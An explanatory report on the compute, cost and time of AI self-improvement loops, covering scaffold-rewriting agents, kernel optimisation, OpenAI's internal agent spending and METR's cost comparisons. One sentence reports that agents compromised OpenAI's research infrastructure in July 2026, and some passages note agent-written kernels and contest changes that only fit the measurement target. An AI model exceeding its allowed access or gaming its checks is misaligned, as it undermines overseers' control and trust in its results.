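# Compute and cost requirements of AI-driven self-improvement loops

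## The steps of a self-improvement cycle and what each one costs

In an AI self-improvement loop, AI systems do work that makes AI systems better, and the better systems do the next round of that work. Part of such a loop already exists. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), though people still choose most of the research directions. How fast the loop can go depends a good deal on how much money, computing power ("compute") and waiting time each round takes.

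The idea of a runaway self-improvement loop goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

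Good expected the first such machine to be very expensive. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, and that a baby Newton would then cost only a small percentage more. But these estimates cover building only one machine. The explosion argument leaves out the cost of designing, testing and building each later machine, and the time each one takes. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think Good's "unquestionably" was too strong for a related reason, because the explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input holds back the loop.

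### What happens in one round

Good's argument leaves out the costs of self-improvement. Dividing a single improvement cycle into steps helps account for them. The first step is to find a change that might help, the second is to test whether it does, and the third is to add it to the system that will carry out the next cycle.

Finding a change involves reading results, forming hypotheses and writing code. The cost of this work is salaries for human researchers and compute for AI agents. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results).

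Testing a new training method takes compute because the usual approach is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Tests on small models take little compute, but they may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the real-world obstacles to automated research the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model at all.

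The cost of the last step, putting the improvement to use, varies most. A better prompt takes effect as soon as someone saves the file, but a better pretraining method helps only once a developer trains a model with it, and a better chip design only once a factory makes the chip.

Cunningham and colleagues' models have separate terms for human labour, compute for running AI researchers, compute for experiments and compute for training. This separation is worth copying because the three kinds of compute largely use the same chips. A company that gives more chips to its AI researchers has fewer left for their experiments until it buys more.

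### Training, inference and the units that count them

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Post-training then adjusts the existing weights. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the model after training. The weights stay fixed, and the model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word.

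Engineers measure the compute used for training and inference in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, and training takes about 6. For a hypothetical model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for every token, writing one token takes about 200 billion FLOP. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as writing 30 trillion tokens. The developer uses the training compute before the model does any work, while inference compute starts near zero and grows with use.

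The amount of training a model needs can change, however. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700. This means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Chan and colleagues use a faster rate, a doubling roughly every four and a half months, based on work on benchmark scores. The rate appears to depend on which capability is held fixed.

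Effective compute is a developer's physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its efficiency on the same chips doubles its effective compute, which is why people take seriously the idea of rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. But the philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even with unlimited effective compute, today's kind of system might still be weak at tasks where there is no clear way to score its answers.

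Chan and colleagues distinguish training efficiency from inference efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to run a system of a given capability. Doubling inference efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, while doubling training efficiency lets them produce a more capable researcher once someone has spent the time and compute to train it.

### What a change needs before it takes effect

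The cost of installing an improvement to AI depends on what has to change. Some improvements need only inference, because the model stays the same and something around it changes, such as its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent). Others need training, which can mean a short post-training run or a whole new model. The rest need new chips.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses a slightly different division. It separates a software loop, in which AI improves algorithms and code, from a chip technology loop, in which AI improves chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI helps make more of them. Time lags range from days for post-training to years for a new chip factory. The software loop includes both inference-only changes and retraining. Grouping them together is sensible for many purposes,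 since neither needs new hardware, but their costs differ greatly, because a new scaffold is free to install and a new pretrained model takes months.

Ord calls the time for one trip round a feedback loop its generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics. His examples range from seconds for an agent that redesigns its own scaffold, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips.

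| Change | What it needs before it takes effect | Forethought's loop | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold or prompt | Inference only | Software | Seconds and up |
| Post-training of an existing model | A short further training run | Software | Days and up |
| New pretrained model | A full training run | Software | Months |
| Better chips | Design work, then manufacturing | Chip technology | Usually years, decades for some new processes |
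| More chips | New fabs | Chip production | Years |

Chan and colleagues focus on software because an improved AI system can return to research almost at once, whereas hardware has to wait for years-long manufacturing and construction. The quick return is realistic for the top row of the table but less so for the third. They later acknowledge that training runs can take three months or more and seem to be the most important of the slow processes that might hold progress back. Developers could work around long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training or by making training more efficient, but nobody yet knows how far either approach can go.

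The fastest loop doesn't necessarily produce the most improvement. Ord notes that very short loops change only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold without changing the model will probably find some gains and then run out. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that real recursive self-improvement requires a system that can enhance its own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. That seems too demanding as a condition for fast progress, since software gains on existing chips have been large. But he is right that a loop confined to cheap changes leaves most of the system unchanged.

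### Why the slowest step sets the pace

Suppose a company releases a new generation of its model every 12 months, after 9 months of research and a 3-month training run. If AI makes the research 10 times faster, the research takes 0.9 months, but the training run still takes 3. Each generation then takes 3.9 months, so the company releases them about 3.1 times as often as before.

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings disappointing gains. If a fraction *p* of the total time goes to work that someone can speed up by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

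1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here *p* is 0.75 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1/0.325, or about 3.1. Making research 100 times faster would raise the speed-up only to 3.9, and even infinitely fast research would raise it to just 1/(1 − *p*), which is 4.

After the research speed-up, effort should go next to shortening training. Training originally took a quarter of the 12-month cycle, and halving it would have saved 1.5 months. It now takes 77% of a 3.9-month cycle, and halving it would shorten the cycle to 2.4 months. Doubling the speed of research again would save less than two weeks.

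Companies can shorten the gap between models by having researchers prepare the next one while the current one trains. Even if the two steps overlap perfectly, the speed-up in the example yields a gain of 3, not 10. The company could release a model every 9 months before the speed-up, because research was the slower step, and every 3 months afterwards, because training is now slower.

A better objection is that the calculation holds the amount of research per generation fixed. The company could keep its 12-month schedule and do ten times as much research in the same 9 months, making each new model a bigger step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to work with AI agents, makes a similar point using Gustafson's law: extra agents can tackle more problems in the same time, even when they can't finish a given problem much sooner. But the extra capacity goes to routine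 problems, and novel ones still need human thought. Ten times the research effort also rarely yields ten times the progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and find the easy ideas first. The 3.1 figure therefore measures only how much sooner the same generation would arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit in a formal model, where the length of the development cycle eventually caps how fast gains can compound.

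The slow step does not have to involve a computer. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

### Money and time come apart

The cost of a round doesn't determine how long it takes. Code review uses little compute, but a backlog of unreviewed changes can delay every later step. An AI system might produce a promising chip design for a modest inference bill, but the design would still have to wait for a fab.

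Work that splits into parallel pieces shows the difference in numbers. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude-powered agents took on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best achievable results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. A single agent working without a break would need 33 days for that many hours. A hundred agents working in perfect parallel would need eight hours, for about the same bill. (The humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so this is a price for one well-defined project and not for research in general.)

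Training runs allow a similar trade, within limits. A run that occupies 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days, and so does one that occupies 20,000 chips for 45 days. If the work divided perfectly, the second run would cost the same in rent and finish in half the time. In practice, it loses some efficiency to moving data between chips, and the company must first obtain the extra 10,000 chips. Extra spending saves much less time at a fab, where the stages of construction and manufacturing have to happen in order.

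The duration of a round limits how many fit into a year, and its price determines whether it is worth running at all. Live Science reports that researchers in China, in a September 2026 paper on self-improving AI, accept that the process becomes redundant if developing and testing each successor takes more resources than the successor's benefits are worth.

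## Improving the software around a fixed model

When a model's weights stay fixed, improvement has to come from changes to the software around it, and nearly all the cost comes from finding and testing those changes.

Some of these changes improve the model's results. Developers can reword the prompts, add tools such as a better file editor, reorganise the rest of the scaffold, or let the model use more inference compute on each task. Others make the same output cheaper to produce. Developers can speed up the kernels, which are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

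### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will do better. Nobody can produce such proofs for a modern AI agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested the new versions instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because weak versions sometimes have strong descendants.

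The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were ones a human engineer might add, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and asking a model to pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

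These results are now dated, but one comparison in the paper still matters. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress tapered off early. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better than the original at improving agents, as a self-improvement loop requires.

Testing accounts for most of the cost. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a successor in which agents share what they have learned, puts a full run at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, mainly for evaluation. One pass through 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test less. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) scores code edits before running them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, limits one set of experiments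 to 1,024 evaluations to save money. *Hyperagents* (2026) instead extends the original design by letting agents edit the procedure that produces their successors.

The most informative successor is probably AIDE², from the company Weco AI, because its agents do AI research and not just general coding. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to propose rewrites of a research agent and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash to run each candidate, since testing a candidate costs much more than proposing one. The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days. Seven beat the best version so far on data hidden from the agent, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

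One of the gains was cheaper inference, which leaves money for more attempts on a fixed budget. The original agent put the full history of its work into its prompts, so they kept growing. The final version used a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

But the loop in that run was not quite closed, because Weco's staff had built the agent that did the rewriting. To test whether a self-improved agent would do the job better, Srikanth and colleagues used one in three further runs and compared them with three led by the human-built agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the self-improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. These runs are too few to show whether either agent is better. The researchers judged that a decisive test of whether each cycle improves the next would be prohibitively expensive,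 even though a single cycle costs little.

Useful scaffold improvements can cost even less. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to improve an existing scaffold for a small open-weight Qwen model with fixed weights. Opus 5 read the logs and found, among other things, that the agent sometimes stopped when a tool's output was cut short and that it accepted claims of success without checking them. Opus 5's fixes raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 30.3% to 40.8%. The budget was $500, excluding Opus 5's inference and the final evaluation.

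Most of that gain came with the first rewrite, and later versions scored about the same. A larger budget didn't reliably help in related experiments, where agents could fine-tune the model as well as change its scaffold. Doubling the budget to $1,000 improved three of four results, two only slightly, and worsened the fourth.

### Faster code on the same chips

Kernels suit automated search because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to boost this kind of work, where checking takes few resources, more than the design of new model architectures.

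Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an influential early example, a coding agent. Gemini models write variants of a program, automatic tests score them, and the best variants go into the prompts for the next attempts. By May 2025 this process had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. For a fleet that cost $10 billion a year to run, that would be worth $70 million a year.

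AlphaEvolve also sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by 23%, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time, since 5.3% × (1 − 1/1.23) is roughly 1%. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that runs 300 to 400 kernel experiments overnight, uses the same law to decide which kernels to optimize.

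A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular part of Google's infrastructure work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was probably larger than Gemini's 1% because Google's engineers had already worked hard on their own code, which left less room for improvement.

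Neither announcement gives the cost of the searches, but academic projects give some idea of it. The full evaluation in *KernelOPT* (2026) used about 1,100 hours on Nvidia H200 chips and 115 million tokens. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour and $5 per million tokens, that comes to just under $4,000. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) used about 1.9 billion tokens, or $9,500 at the same token price, to produce kernels for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without hand-written chip code. One kernel ran 1,101 times as fast as a plain PyTorch version, compared with 52 times for FlashInfer, an existing library of fast kernels.

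Speed-ups that large don't carry over to a whole model, and sometimes the measured speed-up isn't real. Srikanth and colleagues had agents write kernels against a simple timing test, then put the kernels into real training loops. With their starting agent, 55% of cases either crashed in training or lost more than half of the measured speed-up. The rate fell to 32% with the final agent, so relying on the timing test alone would still waste a lot of work.

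Production systems still have plenty to fix, however. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Herschel* how Alibaba looks for wasted time in the systems that serve its models. Over six months, they collected about 17,000 short recordings of running services and found inefficiencies in 23% of them. AI agents write and test the fixes, and experts review each change before it goes further. In one service, an important operation at its most common input size reached only 14.7% of the speed the hardware allowed.

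### GPT-5.6 and its own serving bill

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) described how GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make itself cheaper to run. Working through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model rewrote OpenAI's production kernels. This and its other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model for speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then started and monitored the training run, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The gain required training the small draft model but no change to the large model.

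OpenAI says GPT-5.6 did the kernel rewrites and the draft-model work autonomously. But OpenAI had first trained it to write kernels in two programming languages that the company maintains, and had invested in tools for checking that new kernels compute the right thing. The work was more clearly shared on other parts of the system, where the model helped staff analyse traffic, test new ways of spreading requests across machines, and tune server settings for different workloads. OpenAI gives no percentage for the gains from this shared work.

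A 20% saving on inference is worth most to the companies that run the most of it. If each request costs 0.8 times what it used to, the same chips can do 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much inference. A company that spends $1 billion a year on serving would save $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day. If finding the better kernels had cost $1 million, the company would recover that in two days. A start-up that spends $100,000 a year on serving would save only $20,000 a year and would need 50 years to recover the same amount.

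### Trading inference against training

A developer can also get better results from a fixed model by letting it work longer on each task. The model can write out more reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. This works immediately, but the developer pays for the extra compute on every task, and each further gain tends to cost more.

Srikanth and colleagues' final agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 1,790 points at $5 a run on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, and 1,858 points at $20 a run. Quadrupling the spending added 68 points, whereas rewriting the scaffold had added 254 points at an unchanged $5 a run. If each further quadrupling also added 68 points, the next two increases would cost $80 and then $320 a run.

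Training compute can also substitute for inference compute. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This can lower total compute if people use the model enough.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) sets out the break-even point. If one version of a model costs ΔC more to train and saves Δc on every token it handles, and the two are equally good, the extra training pays off after

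Q* = ΔC / Δc

tokens. Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose that a model half the size could match it after training on 40 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6 × 10²⁴ more, but it would save 100 billion FLOP on every token it processed. The extra training would pay for itself after 60 trillion tokens. A company that plans to run a great many AI researchers has good reason to train for cheap inference, while one that needs a few very hard answers may do better to spend on inference.

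This trade also makes falling prices hard to interpret. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the level. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes part of this drop to better hardware, pricing decisions, and developers spending more on training to save on inference, so better software around the model can't explain all of it. Adjusted for hardware, the algorithmic part of the drop is close to the rate of progress in pretraining.

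### How far a fixed model can go

Kernel gains are limited because no program can run faster than the chip allows. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed. They treat such limits as one cause of temporary growth spurts, in which AI-driven progress speeds up and then stalls. The Alibaba operation, at 14.7% of its limit, could still speed up by a factor of nearly seven. Pretraining methods have already improved by a factor of hundreds and seem to have no such limit nearby.

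The limit on scaffolds is harder to define. A better scaffold can help a model use the abilities it has, but it can't add abilities the model lacks. The Terminal-Bench results are consistent with this. After Opus 5's fixes, the number of tasks that the Qwen model solved on all three attempts rose from 15 to 26, while the number it solved at least once rose only from 41 to 48. Part of the gain was therefore reliability on tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. Even after the fixes, it failed all three attempts at 41 of the 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also describe their system as limited by its underlying model. They suggest letting agents rewrite the training code as well, but the loop would then no longer be cheap.

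The height of this ceiling is uncertain. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a frozen model guarantees only that progress will eventually level off. Before then, progress might speed up for a while as new tools let an agent make changes it couldn't make before. The idea is reasonable, but the paper proposes an experiment to test it and does not run it. The systems above give the idea little support so far, since the Terminal-Bench scaffold stopped improving after about one rewrite, and AIDE² found its seven improvements at a fairly steady rate over eight days.

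Scaffold gains can carry over to a new model. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best scaffold to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% with the original scaffold. AIDE²'s improvements also carried over to stronger models, but the strongest of them, Claude Fable 5, showed no clear benefit on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, possibly because a very capable model needs less help from its scaffold.

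Kernels are different because a new chip or model design often needs new ones, which creates new opportunities for easy gains. Alibaba's engineers kept finding speed-ups for up to eight weeks after the release of each of five flagship models. But some of this work only brings new systems up to the standard of the old ones, so multiplying each year's gains together would overstate the total improvement.

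The best reply to all these limits is that a cycle that needs little compute can be useful even if it eventually stops, because the compute it saves can go into cycles that need more. Suppose a company uses 50,000 chips to serve customers and 30,000 for experiments. A 20% saving on serving frees 10,000 chips, and if all of them go to experiments, experimental compute rises by a third without the company buying anything. This boost happens only once, and only if growing customer demand doesn't use up the freed chips first. OpenAI describes demand as growing faster than its capacity, so a good share of the freed chips will probably go to serving customers.

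## What AI agents cost when they do the research

An AI company's researchers use some of its inference capacity to run agents that look for the next improvement. The company pays for every token these agents use, whether the result is a new prompt, a new model or a new chip.

At each step, an agent's model reads the task and the record of everything so far, then writes an instruction, such as a command to run or an edit to a file. The scaffold carries out the instruction and adds the output to the record, which the model rereads in full before the next step. In a long task, most of the tokens come from this rereading. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 400,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has read about 40 million tokens in total. After 400 steps it has read about 160 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read.

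Developers can limit this growth by storing the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, which makes rereading much cheaper. They can also have the agent replace old records with a summary, as AIDE²'s final agent did. But agents can start other agents, and each one adds to the cost.

### OpenAI's internal bill

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its own use of coding agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day on these agents at API list prices. Outside developers pay those prices to use the models in their own software. A November follow-up under the same main title put October's median at $2,400. The September figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

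| Daily agent use at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Over 250 working days, October's median would come to $600,000 a year and the 90th percentile to $5.75 million. For comparison, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assumes that a junior AI researcher earns $150 an hour, or $1,200 a day. So at list prices the median researcher's agents already cost twice as much as a junior colleague. (OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.)

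*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, fits the recent trend. Growth was nearly as fast earlier in the year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 median use in the company's research department was 56 times its November 2025 level, which means it doubled about every five weeks. This growth can't go on for long, because another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher's use to nearly $10 million a day.

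The agents also run for longer, and more of them run at once. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. The October figure was 5.7 per researcher after an elevenfold rise, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent-workday measures only running time, so eight hours stuck on a broken script count as much as eight hours spent finding a better training method. OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the research, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

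The spending and runtime figures together give a rough minimum price for an agent-hour. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day each and the next four tenths at least $2,400, the average across all researchers is at least $3,260 a day. Dividing that by the runtime of 5.7 eight-hour days gives about $71 an hour. That is around half of METR's hourly figure for a person and about three times the $22.50 in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models.

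OpenAI's own cost is lower than the list price. An API price has to help cover idle capacity, sales, model training and profit, while an extra hour of internal use adds little cost beyond chip time and electricity. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI does not disclose its internal costs. If running the models cost an arbitrary 40% of the list price, October's median would be $960 a day.

The list price is still informative when chips are scarce. If customers want more inference than OpenAI can supply, OpenAI could have sold the chip time it uses for research at close to the list price. Its cash cost may be $960, but it also gives up most of $2,400 in sales.

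Agents also need monitoring, which takes more inference. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. Monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the inference it checks, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (Irtafax). If that applied to all research use, it would add $480 to a $2,400 bill, and a fixed set of chips could run about 17% fewer agents.

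### What the money buys

In October, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success rates also varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. In the broader categories that TechRadar lists, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

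The 25% success rate for serving code is compatible with GPT-5.6 having rewritten OpenAI's production kernels a few months earlier, because a low success rate does little harm when an automatic test can throw out the failures. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are obvious and independent of each other, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. That is the cost of four attempts at a 25% success rate and about 1.3 attempts at 79%.

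Many failures are not obvious, though. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of *h*, the average cost of a success becomes

(*c* + *h*) / *p*.

Suppose an attempt at a three-hour task costs $20 in inference and half an hour of checking costs $75. At a 46% success rate, each success costs about $207, less than half of the $450 that a person would cost at METR's wage. At a 25% success rate, each success costs $380, which removes most of the saving. Halving the price of inference would help much less than raising the success rate, because it would only reduce the cost per success at 46% from $207 to $185.

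Researchers may have learned which tasks to give to agents, which would raise these success rates even if the models had stayed the same. Agents also still relied on people for longer work. In the months before September's report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, interprets the same data more sceptically. At OpenAI, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for unclear requests and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He seems right that benchmark results don't transfer directly. But 80% is a sensible standard for work that nobody will check, and the calculation above shows that a much lower success rate can be worth the cost when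 checking is quick.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents will stay affordable as they take on longer tasks. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and that this share has not risen. Ord raises the possibility that costs will grow faster than the length of the tasks agents can do, which would make the most advanced agents less competitive with people over time.

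OpenAI's bills suggest that the 3% figure doesn't apply to everyday research. At 3% of human cost, a three-hour task would take $13.50 of inference, and $2,400 would pay for about 180 attempts a day. With a 46% success rate, the median researcher would get the equivalent of about 245 hours of human work every day. OpenAI's reports give no evidence of gains that large, so failed attempts, rereading, and work that nobody would have paid a person to do probably account for much of the spending.

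Staff still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, someone who would give up 40% of their team thinks the remaining 60% with agents would get at least as much done as the whole team without them, which means each person would be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The answers are hypothetical, and the respondents don't pay for the agents. They would give up a smaller share of compute than of staff, which fits the view that compute for experiments is the scarcer input.

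### How many agents a training cluster could run

A company that can train a very large model can also run a huge number of copies of it. A future training run of 10²⁹ FLOP that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need a cluster that performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP per second.

Now suppose that the company uses the same cluster for inference, with a model that uses a trillion weights for each token. At 2 FLOP per weight, one token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP, and an agent that writes 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The number of agents is then

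1.16 × 10²² / (2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 58 million.

These agents would run 24 hours a day, so they would do about 174 million eight-hour workdays of work every day. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, which is enough for five such agents. The company would therefore need the equivalent of about 12 million H100s running at full speed.

The real number of agents would be lower, because inference uses chips less efficiently than training does. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Serving many agents together spreads this time across them but doesn't eliminate it. The estimate also leaves out the computing power agents need to read. If these losses cut capacity by 90%, 5.8 million agents would remain, still far more than the number of people who do AI research.

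Running this many agents may not speed up progress in proportion. Human researchers already duplicate each other's work, and copies of one model probably do so more, because they tend to have similar ideas. Economists account for this duplication with an exponent. In one economic model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the rate of progress depends on research labour raised to a power λ. If λ were 0.5, then 10,000 times as much labour would make progress only 100 times as fast.

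The chips that agents need for experiments can also run short, and so can human labour. Agents need people as long as they lack good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and Cunningham and colleagues note that extra inference is worth less when human labour does not grow with it. Even if one person could direct a hundred agents at once, 58 million agents would need 580,000 supervisors.

### What humans and agents achieve per dollar

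METR has proposed a way to measure how quickly the returns to spending on agents fall. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and human researchers would make the same progress on a problem. Humans become better value than the agent only above that budget.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500.

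METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held up when METR retimed their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a total speed-up of about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would buy a speed-up of about 4%.

The agents found a few good ideas. GPT-5.5 reorganised how the program loads its data, and the contest's maintainer called that the "coolest one" of the batch. But much of the rest was small adjustments to settings, and some changes worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target. The maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

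METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples cheaply and then stalls, and a second copy doesn't help because it can't reach any higher. For the same reason, if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, a company can't expect ten times the gain from running it ten times.

The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human progress, which METR could estimate only roughly. The estimate leaves out around 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and chatting about ideas.

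| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison may also be unfair to the agents, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its set-up encouraged waste. A less wasteful set-up would reach the same speed-up at lower cost, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum by much. METR also didn't test people and agents working together, which is how OpenAI's researchers mostly work. The results date from July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. If a future agent's returns fell no faster than a human's, the two curves would never cross. METR says that if this held across the field, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

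### Open-ended research on a $3,000 budget

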